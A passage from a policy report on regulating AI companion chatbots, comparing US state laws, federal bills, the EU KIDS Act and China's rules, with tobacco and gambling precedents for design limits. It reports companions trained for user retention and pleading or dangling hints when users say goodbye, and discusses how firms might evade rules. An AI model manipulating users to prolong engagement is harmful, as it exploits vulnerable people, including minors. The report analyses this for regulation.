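| Purpose | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Human-like features | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Memory across sessions | Usually | If memory is on | If it keeps customer history | If it remembers the player |
| Actual use | Usually | Depends on the threshold | No | Rarely |
| Training objective | If tuned for engagement | If tuned for engagement or approval | If trained on satisfaction scores | If tuned for engagement |

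Human-like features look like the best starting point for deciding which products the rules cover. That test would include the case of the man with the divorce, and legislators can write exemptions for the shop and the game. It works better to regulate training objectives than to use them to decide who must follow the rules.

Some evidence suggests that the rules should cover general chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that general assistants also have the traits that produce dependency, and that teenagers' use of AI as a confidant matters more than AI romance. In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, 59% of those who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). Such regret isn't addiction, as Galissaire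 notes, but a law limited to companion apps would leave much of it unaddressed.

### The twelve state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws that twelve US states had passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by that date. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

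The laws define a companion in two main ways. Most cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which includes general chatbots. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business bots or other narrow uses, such as a limited feature in a video game.

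The narrower style can still include general chatbots, depending on the wording. California's SB 243, whose main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, whatever the maker intended, so it probably covers ChatGPT. The law exempts game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. The blacksmith would lose this exemption if his studio connected him to a model that would talk about the player's depression.

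New York's first companion law, from 2025, is much narrower. Under the definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a companion simulates a sustained human relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier interactions and preferences to personalise the conversation;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

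The word "and" joins the three, so the law covers only systems that have all of them. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives the maker of a general chatbot a second way to avoid coverage.

New York then adopted a much broader definition. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars operators from offering certain features, such as simulated emotions and flattery, unless they have established that the user is an adult. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", subject to exemptions. All four invented products fit that definition if they run on generative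 AI, so whether the law applies to each one depends on the exemptions.

The exemptions for customer service and for research and technical help apply only if the bot can't respond on other topics. A shop loses the customer service exemption if it uses a general model for its chat window and lets it answer a teenager who writes about a break-up. Game characters get no exemption.

Business groups opposed this breadth. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered products such as tutoring tools, coding assistants and voice assistants without good reason. The final text partly meets this objection by exempting single-purpose tools, but a homework helper that can also chat about football would still have to comply. The burden of complying depends on the duties, however. A maths tutor that never flatters or claims to have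 feelings has much less to change than a companion app, so a broad definition does less damage when the duties concern specific behaviour.

The number of states with AI companion laws has become a poor guide to what the law requires. S9051B gave New York the special protections for minors that its 2025 law lacked. Brinsa describes another new California law, SB 1119, which requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, with risk assessments and audits. New York's wording may change again. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that governors there can negotiate changes known as chapter amendments.

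### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would cover companions, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill applies to "AI chatbots" and would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July on a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would cover only companion chatbots.

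Representative Becca Balint's Addictive Design Act instead targets features. It would bar companies from offering minors chatbot features that foster dependence or compulsive use, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected minor, as *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports. These features include avatars and typing bubbles (the moving dots that suggest someone is writing a reply), which many customer service bots also have.

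The two chambers of Congress disagree about how strict children's online safety rules should be. A Senate committee has advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Europe's manipulation ban and the KIDS Act

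The European Union had no law specific to AI companions in May 2026, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. The closest rule is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age. But both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

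*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC that included tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, found that Article 5 is of limited use against companions. It isn't clear which practices count as manipulative, and the harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. The Act's preamble does mention psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that such harm counts, but proving it would be harder. For example, the mild sadness at parting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is unlikely to count as significant harm.

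The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026 (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. Article 14 would cover both AI companions and general conversational chatbots if minors can access them. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise both types of product (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

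The duties are the same for both categories, so Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees little legal significance in the distinction. This strengthens the proposal, because a company gains nothing by relabelling its AI girlfriend as a general assistant. A shop's bot or a game character is harder to classify because it might belong to neither category, and Roeingh finds the boundaries difficult to predict.

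### Redesigning a product to escape the definition

Tobacco companies have repeatedly escaped rules by making small changes to their products. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours other than menthol. Federal law distinguished cigarettes from cigars partly by whether the wrapper contained tobacco, so companies could still sell flavoured "little cigars" that looked and smoked much like cigarettes.

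A 2009 tax change made small cigars more expensive than cheap large ones. Cigars counted as large if they weighed more than three pounds per thousand, so some makers added a little weight. According to the US Government Accountability Office, monthly sales of small cigars fell from about 430 million in January 2009 to 60 million in September 2011, while sales of large cigars rose from 411 million to more than a billion. Later, when federal tobacco rules covered only nicotine from tobacco, some vape companies switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. Congress closed that gap in 2022.

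Bookmakers tried something similar in Britain in April 2019, when the government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the gambling machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Two chains quickly launched roulette-style games with stakes of up to £500, which they offered as bets rather than as machine games. The chains withdrew the games after the regulator objected.

In all these cases the companies changed a detail that the definition depended on but few customers cared about. New York's 2025 definition also depends on such a detail, because it covers only systems that ask unprompted emotional questions. A companion's maker could replace "How are you feeling?" with "You sounded tired last night", a change users would hardly notice, and then argue that the law no longer applied, including its duty to respond to suicidal users.

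If a rule defines the products it covers by a trait that is itself harmful, a company that removes the trait to avoid the rule also removes the harm. For example, a company that stops its companion from pleading with users when they say goodbye, so that a rule on pleading won't apply, has done what the legislature wanted. Exemptions need similar care. If the law exempts products "marketed" as productivity tools, a company could qualify by changing its slogan. An exemption for bots that refuse to discuss anything but deliveries would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can test that in a few minutes.

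Companies can also influence the definition before it becomes law. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and the level of protection depends on the kind of rule. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws pass this test, which is called strict scrutiny. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content has to pass a milder test, intermediate scrutiny. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, the state needs only a rational basis.

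In 2011 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children and struck it down, partly because the research showed correlation rather than causation. The long-term studies of AI companions also show only correlation, and none of the trials included children.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She let product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the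 ideas expressed in it.

Judge Conway's ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech. It doesn't bind other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. A legislature would therefore be unwise to rely on courts treating chatbot output as something other than speech.

New York's S9051B is vulnerable because many of its restrictions depend on what the chatbot says, including restrictions on outputs framed as personal opinions and on flattery "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language raises First Amendment concerns. Vagueness is also a separate legal problem, because companies must be able to tell what a law forbids. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that",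 which could be either encouragement or illegal flattery.

### Rules on training and the "addictive feeds" cases

A rule on training may have a better chance in court. Suppose a state prohibited companies from rewarding a model for the predicted chance that a minor will write again. The rule would apply regardless of what a chatbot discusses, and an inspector could check compliance by reading the reward definitions, without judging the chatbot's replies. The state could then argue that it was regulating a commercial practice rather than an opinion.

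Litigation over social media feeds is the best guide so far to what the law allows. A 2024 California law, SB 976, restricts "addictive feeds", which select posts based on a user's past behaviour, for minors whose parents have not consented. NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court refused to block the feed restrictions, because NetChoice had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, because it considered this a restriction based on content.

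The difference is encouraging for a rule on training, but the court only rejected a broad challenge to the feed restrictions. It did not declare them constitutional, and individual companies could still bring their own challenges. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it curates posts according to its own standards, but left open whether feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour are also expression. Chai's 2023 reward model, which predicted whether users would keep writing, resembles those feeds. A developer that trains a model to be kind or funny has a stronger claim to be expressing something.

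A rule about training wouldn't settle the legal question either, because a ban on training a model to flatter would still depend on the content of its replies. Even a content-neutral rule could face intermediate scrutiny, and the state would then need evidence that the practice does harm and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Experiments like the one on goodbyes would be more useful evidence than surveys of lonely users.

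Few current laws take this approach. Even Article 14 of the KIDS Act doesn't expressly address model training, as Roeingh points out.

### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state laws, and the technology industry has urged it to do so for AI. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that would make compliance difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the exception would cover much of what the companion laws do, but protections for adults are more exposed to a federal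 override.

Tobacco cases show that whether a state or local rule survives can depend on how the federal override is worded. A 1969 federal law barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and in 2001 the Supreme Court used it to strike down Massachusetts' limits on cigarette advertisements near schools. The 2009 tobacco law barred states from setting their own product standards but let them restrict sales. When Los Angeles County banned the sale of flavoured tobacco, R.J. Reynolds argued that the ban was a product standard. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in 2022 as a restriction on sales.

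If Congress wrote a similar clause for chatbots, a state might lose the power to tell companies how to train a model but keep the power to stop them from offering it to minors. The state would then lose the training rule, even though that rule looks safer under the First Amendment.

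## Setting limits on design

Once a legislature knows which products it can cover, it can ban particular features. Gambling regulators have set such product standards for banknote slots, bet sizes and the speed of play. Health authorities have set them for cigarette flavours, and the United States has proposed one for nicotine. Some of these standards changed behaviour a great deal, while others had so little effect that it is hard to tell whether they worked.

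### Norway's slot machine reform

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, which more than 100 private companies ran in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. As more people sought treatment for gambling, the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines. The private companies fought this through every level of the Norwegian courts and lost. A government ban on note acceptors meant that from July 2006 the machines could take only coins, and at the end of June 2007 they were all removed.

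*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes their replacements, which arrived mainly from 2009. There were about a fifth as many, all connected to a central server. Players had to use a personal card, so the server could stop anyone who reached the maximum loss. They could also set lower limits or bar themselves from playing.

Engebø and colleagues combined phone surveys of about 28,000 people from 2005 to 2018 and used a statistical model to estimate how many had gambled in the past year:

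| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino-style games, Norwegian or foreign | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The share of people playing slot machines fell by 17.2 percentage points after the ban, while the shares using bingo halls and foreign websites each rose by 0.6 points. Even if all the new bingo and website customers were former slot machine players, they would account for only 7% of the fall. But the survey didn't measure spending, so a few heavy gamblers who moved to foreign sites could have lost as much as they had on slot machines.

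The response rates were also low, at about 10% in June 2010 and 4% in June 2020. Engebø works for the Norwegian Gaming Authority, which commissioned the surveys. Neither problem could plausibly have produced a fall this large.

Studies that followed the same people over time support the result. Engebø and colleagues cite one that questioned 1,293 former slot machine players before and after the ban. They gambled less often afterwards and had fewer gambling problems. In another study, half of the frequent players cut down or stopped.

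The reform combined several measures, so these studies can't show how much the card and the loss limit contributed. In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering online casino games with compulsory loss limits. Use of foreign sites then stayed fairly steady, but the share of Norwegians who played such games more than tripled. A safer product may therefore attract new customers even if it keeps other people away from riskier products.

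### What happened when machines stopped taking notes

The ban on note acceptors is easier to judge because it came a year before the machines disappeared. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, surveyed about 20,000 Norwegian students aged 13 to 19 each year from 2004 to 2006. Gambling didn't change significantly between 2004 and 2005. In 2006, after the ban, students played slot machines 20% less often, and the share with gambling problems was 20% lower.

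The heaviest gamblers seem to have cut back most. In a follow-up analysis, the share of students who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) includes that analysis among the 86 studies it reviews.

Australia's Northern Territory did the opposite. Until 2013, machines in its pubs and clubs took only $1 coins, up to a total of $250. The government then allowed notes and raised the limit to $1,000. *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* (Stevens and Livingstone, 2019) found that losses in these venues had been flat after inflation, but rose by 47% over the next four years, with yearly increases of 19%, 9%, 8% and 5%. Losses fell by 13% over the same period in the territory's two casinos, where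 machines had always taken notes.

Some gamblers may have moved from the casinos to the pubs. The government also let venues install more machines from late 2015, but the first and largest increase came before then. Together with the Norwegian surveys, this is good evidence that a small inconvenience can matter when it interrupts play.

### Smaller bets and slower reels

In an experiment in Australian gambling venues, Sharpe and colleagues had some machines modified to test several limits separately, and observed 779 gamblers, about a fifth of whom had gambling problems. When the maximum bet was $1 instead of $10, people placed fewer bets and lost less. Slowing the reels from one spin every 3.5 seconds to one every 5 seconds made little difference.

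Limiting stakes can reduce a gambler's losses much more than slowing the machine. Suppose a machine keeps 10% of all stakes and a man bets $10 on every spin. He loses about $1,029 an hour at 3.5 seconds a spin, and $720 at 5 seconds. With a $1 limit, he loses only about $103 an hour, even at the faster speed. The limit doesn't help someone who bets 50 cents a spin, but she was already losing much less.

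The experiment also restricted the largest banknote a machine would accept, and this didn't reduce gambling either. The result differs from Norway's, perhaps because players can feed small notes into a machine quite quickly, while Norwegian players needed many coins.

Laboratory studies of speed give mixed results, according to *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017). In a small Danish experiment with two-second spins, 60% of pathological gamblers kept playing until someone told them to stop, compared with 7% of other gamblers. In a Canadian experiment, people played more games at 5 seconds a spin than at 15, but they didn't spend more time or money. Speed may well matter, but an extra second and a half was apparently too small a change.

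### Britain's changes to online slots

In October 2021 Britain required every spin on an online slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, which keeps the reels spinning without the player pressing anything, and stopped games from celebrating payouts that were no larger than the stake. (A legal limit on stakes followed only in 2025.)

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before the changes with the six months after, using data from a sample of companies. The share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, which the regulator presents as a sign of less intense play. But the total number of sessions rose from 32.6 million a month to 39.2 million, so the number of long sessions rose by about 6%.

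The share of long sessions can fall without anyone playing less. Suppose a site has 100 sessions a day, 8 of them long, and new customers add 20 short ones. The share of long sessions drops from 8% to 6.7%, although the original customers play as much as before.

The figures for money are slightly more encouraging. The share of accounts that lost more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, and the share of spins with bets above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. The share of accounts losing more than £50 stayed almost the same. There was no comparison group, and the months before the changes were mostly in spring and summer, while the months after were mostly in autumn and winter. The changes may have helped a little, but a regulator would need to follow individual accounts to know.

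### Compulsory and voluntary limits

Gambling companies often prefer limits that customers can choose to set. A randomised trial tested this approach with 4,328 online gamblers in Finland. McAuliffe and colleagues describe it as arguably the best-designed study in their review. A prompt to set a deposit limit made people much more likely to set one. Over the next 90 days, however, the people who saw the prompt lost as much money and gambled on as many days as those who didn't.

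Gamblers who chose their own limits may have set them too high to ever reach, or moved to another site when they did reach them. Norway's system addresses both problems because the state sets a maximum and one server enforces it across all the machines. It also requires every player to register, so gamblers give up some privacy.

Forced breaks have had inconsistent effects. Five-second pauses between bets led people to play fewer rounds in two experiments, but breaks of three and eight minutes made Australian students crave blackjack more. Restricting the number of gambling machines isn't reliable either. Revenue rose in South Australia after the state reduced the number allowed at each venue, presumably because customers could still find an unoccupied one.

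McAuliffe and colleagues concluded that no measure had unambiguous evidence behind it. The median study had only 136 participants, and 93% showed no sign that the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The team also estimated how well the results would replicate, based on how far the published findings cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance. In their main analysis, they estimated that about 65% of the significant findings would be significant again in an exact repeat, with a plausible range of 47% to 84%.

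Sixty-four per cent of the main results were statistically significant, but the model's estimate for all studies run, including unpublished ones, was 31%. The gap suggests that some non-significant results were never published, though the estimate is too uncertain to prove it. Only four of the 86 studies looked at actual regulations, so the case for strong limits rests largely on a few places where the rules changed, and none of those changes was randomised.

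### Flavours and nicotine in cigarettes

Flavour bans have reduced smoking somewhat. Canada finished banning menthol cigarettes in 2017, and in a follow-up survey 22% of menthol smokers had quit, compared with 15% of other smokers. In the United States, Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) estimated that the 2009 ban on flavours other than menthol made teenagers 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes but 34% more likely to smoke cigars, which still came in flavours.

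California ended sales of menthol cigarettes in December 2022. R.J. Reynolds soon offered "non-menthol" versions of its brands there, some of which contained a synthetic coolant that produced much the same sensation. In 2024 the state extended its ban to products that produce a cooling sensation. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a national menthol ban in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

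A nicotine standard goes further because it removes most of the substance that makes people want to continue. In a six-week trial by Donny and colleagues (2015), 840 smokers who weren't trying to quit received free cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine. By the end, those whose cigarettes had an ordinary 15.8 milligrams per gram of tobacco were smoking 21.3 a day, while those whose cigarettes had 0.4 milligrams were smoking 14.9, or 30% fewer. Smokers of "light" cigarettes can get more nicotine by puffing harder, but the low-nicotine group couldn't make up the difference this way because the tobacco itself contained so little.

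A smaller cut of two-thirds, to 5.2 milligrams of nicotine, had almost no effect, and smokers given those cigarettes still smoked 20.8 a day. In a later trial of 1,250 smokers, Hatsukami and colleagues (2018) found that an immediate cut to very low nicotine reduced exposure to toxic chemicals more than a gradual one, although more people in the immediate group dropped out. Many participants in these trials also smoked ordinary cigarettes. A national standard would make those harder to get, but people could still buy them on the black market.

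In January 2025 the FDA proposed a maximum of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, about 4% of the level in the trial's ordinary cigarettes. It accepted comments until September 2025 but appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. New Zealand passed a similar limit in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. No country has yet shown what a nicotine limit does outside a trial.

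### Five limits for companions

A regulator could apply the same approach to AI companions in several ways:

| Limit | Closest precedent | Likely evasion | Cost to users who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training reward for retention | Nicotine standard | Reward a substitute, or choose versions by retention | Low |
| No guilt or pleading when users leave | Ban on celebrating disguised losses | Arouse curiosity instead | Very low, except in emergencies |
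| Limited memory | None that fits well | Have users supply their history again | High |
| Session or night-time limits | Compulsory loss limits | Start a new chat or open another app | High for isolated users |
| No unprompted messages | Autoplay ban | Use daily rewards or cliffhangers | Low if users can request messages |

The rules on goodbyes and unprompted messages are the easiest to justify with current evidence, and an inspector can check compliance from outside the company. A ban on training companions to retain users could do more to change how they behave, but enforcing it requires access to company records. Limits on memory and time could harm some users, so they need better evidence, at least for adults.

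Of four jurisdictions with recent laws or proposals on these features, only China has rules in force. Its measures took effect on 15 July 2026, and the state news agency Xinhua (2026) calls them the country's first dedicated rules for human-like AI services. New York's restrictions for minors start in January 2027, and Europe's KIDS Act is still a proposal. PolicyRisk's *Addictive Design Act of 2026* lists Representative Balint's bill in the US Congress as introduced.

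The penalties differ widely. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that China's highest fines are about $30,000, so a large company would worry much more about an order to stop offering the service. The American bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation but counts a related series of events as one violation, so it may be milder than news reports of $5,000 per affected minor suggested.

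### Banning retention as a training reward

None of the four clearly bans training a companion to retain users. The New York State Senate's text restricts features that "optimize user engagement" only if doing so overrides the companion's safety guardrails. China forbids services designed to induce addiction and has detailed rules on training data, but Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no rules on training rewards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest because it covers any element designed to ensure that a minor "continues to use the AI chatbot", which could include a model trained for that purpose.

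A company barred from training its companion on retention could train on another signal that has the same effect, much as cigarette makers in California replaced a banned ingredient with one that works the same way. Chai, for example, raised retention by rewarding replies that users did not ask to replace. The company could also drop retention from training but still use it to choose between finished versions.

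Choosing between versions can have a large effect. Suppose a company tests 20 versions a month whose retention rates vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 0.9 points. If the company builds on the winner each time and the gains add up, ten rounds would raise 30-day retention from 15% to about 24%. Real gains would be smaller, because some versions would win by chance and improvements get harder to find.

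The ban should therefore cover choosing which version to launch as well as training. Companies should still be allowed to measure retention, since a sudden drop may be the first sign that an update has broken something. A workable rule might let a company use retention to detect faults but not to choose between versions, and require it to keep experiment logs so that a regulator can check compliance.

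The nicotine trial is a reason to doubt that partial limits would work here. In the earlier example of two replies to a user who says goodnight, the chatbot chose the clingy reply whenever the weight on continuation was above 0.4. A rule that made the company halve the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 would not change the chatbot's reply.

Removing the reward for continued conversation would probably do users little harm. Some would find their companion a little duller, because that reward also favours lively replies. The company could still train for liveliness directly, by asking people which replies they found interesting.

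### Letting users leave

Britain's ban on celebrating disguised losses is the precedent for a rule on goodbyes. Stevens and Livingstone note that Queensland and Tasmania also forbid gambling machines from playing winning sounds for these losses. Like those rules, a rule on goodbyes removes one misleading signal and changes nothing else.

China has the clearest rule on letting users leave. Providers must give users an easy way out, such as a button or a spoken command, and must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. They may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The draft applied this duty only to "emotional companionship services", a term it didn't define (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, the final version applies it to all the human-like services that the measures cover.

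New York instead restricts "emotional appeals" to minors. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The restriction would cover a companion that pleads that it exists only for the user, but it might not cover one that hints it has one more thing to say. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, that hint kept people in the conversation longer than any other reply. China's wording looks stronger here because it doesn't depend on which emotion the companion uses.

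A regulator could close the gap by allowing the companion only one short reply after a user says goodbye, with no questions, requests or new subjects. Few users would miss what this rule forbids. But some people say goodbye because they intend to kill themselves, and a cheerful "Sleep well!" is then a terrible answer, so the rule needs an exception for signs of danger. China's measures separately require providers to intervene when they detect a threat to life, so the two duties have to be read together.

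### Limiting memory

Gambling offers no good precedent for limiting a companion's memory, and Norway's player card even supports keeping it. The card protects players because the server records how much each of them has lost. A companion that stores nothing can't detect that a user has talked about the same grievance every night for a month.

Three of the four texts nevertheless restrict memory for minors. New York bars a chatbot from using what a minor has revealed about health or personal matters if the minor revealed it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a girl mentions a panic attack at 9 p.m. and opens a new session at 7 the next morning, the chatbot can't use what she said, even though only ten hours have passed. The law doesn't define a session, however, so a company might keep one open overnight and argue that the chatbot can use the information until 9 a.m.

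The law has no exception for safety. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what the child said about the allergy to warn them.

Article 14 of the KIDS Act handles this better. By default, a system could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who talked about suicide the evening before, which the chatbot should remember. But a company has to store conversations to find out which ones will matter for safety, so it could keep everything and claim that it was only being careful. The regulator would then have to check how the system uses stored information, which is harder than checking that it stores nothing.

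The American bill lists "storing and using personal information from previous conversations" as an addictive feature. Like New York's law, it makes no exception for emergencies.

Companies could get around New York's limit by storing the chatbot's memory on the user's phone. At the end of each chat, an app could save a summary there and offer a button that pastes it into the next conversation. The company would then have received the information only seconds before using it, although a court might not accept this workaround.

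It is also unclear how much a memory limit would reduce attachment, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots seemed more personal even without memory.

A strict limit on what a companion remembers would be a heavy burden for adults. A widow, for example, would have to explain every evening that her husband is dead. A milder alternative would be to let adults see and delete what the companion remembers. China already requires providers to let users delete their chat history.

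### Limiting time

A time limit is the closest equivalent to Norway's loss limit, but it is less precise because time spent with an AI companion isn't always a loss.

The American bill treats "maintaining a conversation for longer than two hours" as an addictive feature for minors. An app could get around this limit by ending the conversation after 119 minutes and immediately opening a new one. The limit would work better combined with the bill's restriction on memory, because the new conversation would start without the user's personal details and the user would at least notice a break.

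For AI companions, China requires time limits in a special mode for minors and only reminders for adults. Its experience with video games suggests that time limits may have only modest effects. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common afterward, though they couldn't separate minors from adults in the data. Children can borrow a parent's account to play games, and could do the same to use a companion.

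A user who reaches the limit on one companion app can switch to another. Norway could enforce its limits across gambling machines because a single company ran them all. To do the same for companion apps, a government would need a shared identity system, and whoever ran it would know which companions each person used and for how long. Many people would reasonably find that loss of privacy worse than the overuse the limits were meant to prevent.

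Night-time limits are easier to justify for children, who need the sleep, than for adults. A man who can't sleep after a bereavement may want to talk at 3 a.m. because nobody he knows is awake. Cutting him off could be unkind and dangerous.

Norsk Tipping's online games suggest a compromise for adults. Players must set their own loss limit before they start, within a maximum that applies to everyone. A companion app could likewise ask each new user to choose a daily time limit and delay any increase until the next day. Someone content with four hours a day could choose four hours. But the Finnish trial suggests that such limits would reduce use very little without a maximum.

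### Limiting unprompted messages

Britain's autoplay ban makes a gambler press a button for every spin. Similarly, under a ban on unprompted messages, only the user could start a conversation. A bill before the U.S. Congress lists high-frequency notifications among the "manipulative engagement features" of chatbot companies. The companion app Linky uses such notifications.

Most current proposals address only part of this. New York's law would cover a message such as "I'm worried about you, are you sad today?" because it restricts unprompted emotional questions directed at minors. It probably wouldn't cover "Your story continues!" The KIDS Act focuses on companions inside social networks, video platforms and games. Under the act, these companions could not switch themselves on or appear prominently, and the platform could not encourage minors to use them.

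The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies on parents to set limits. Children under 13 would need a family account that lets parents turn off notifications and engagement rewards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). Ambrose considers the bill flawed but prefers this approach to a general ban, because children and families differ.

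The Finnish trial shows the risk of relying on optional settings, since people can use a tool without changing their behaviour. But the bill sets the safeguards to their most protective level by default, so a child would have the strictest version even if a parent never opened the settings. The bill therefore depends less on parents than ordinary controls would.

If companies couldn't send notifications, they could give users a reason to return before the conversation ends. A companion might end the evening by promising to reveal a secret tomorrow, or the app might offer a reward that expires at midnight. A rule would have to cover these tactics too, which is easy for expiring rewards but harder for secrets, because a good story also leaves people wanting more.

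Some unprompted messages are useful. An elderly man may want his companion to remind him to take his pills, and someone who has just left hospital after a crisis may want hers to check on her each morning. The rule could allow any message a user has asked for, at the time and on the subject she chose. It should also let her cancel all of them with a single setting.

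## Writing disclosures and warnings

A disclosure rule leaves the product alone and makes the company tell people something about it. Legislators like such rules because they cost companies little and leave the choice to the user. A company could disclose four different things about a companion:

- what it is ("You are talking to an AI"), so that nobody mistakes it for a person;
- what risk it carries ("Heavy use may lead to dependence"), so that people use it less or more carefully;
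- how this user is using it ("You chatted for 19 hours last week"), so that she can compare her use with what she intended;
- how the company designed it ("We trained this character to keep people writing"), so that users can discount its pleas and outsiders can check the company's claims.

Tobacco regulators have relied mostly on risk warnings. Gambling regulators have also tried messages about the player's own behaviour. AI companion laws mostly require companies to say what the product is, but experiments give little reason to expect these disclosures to have much effect.

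### Text and picture warnings on cigarettes

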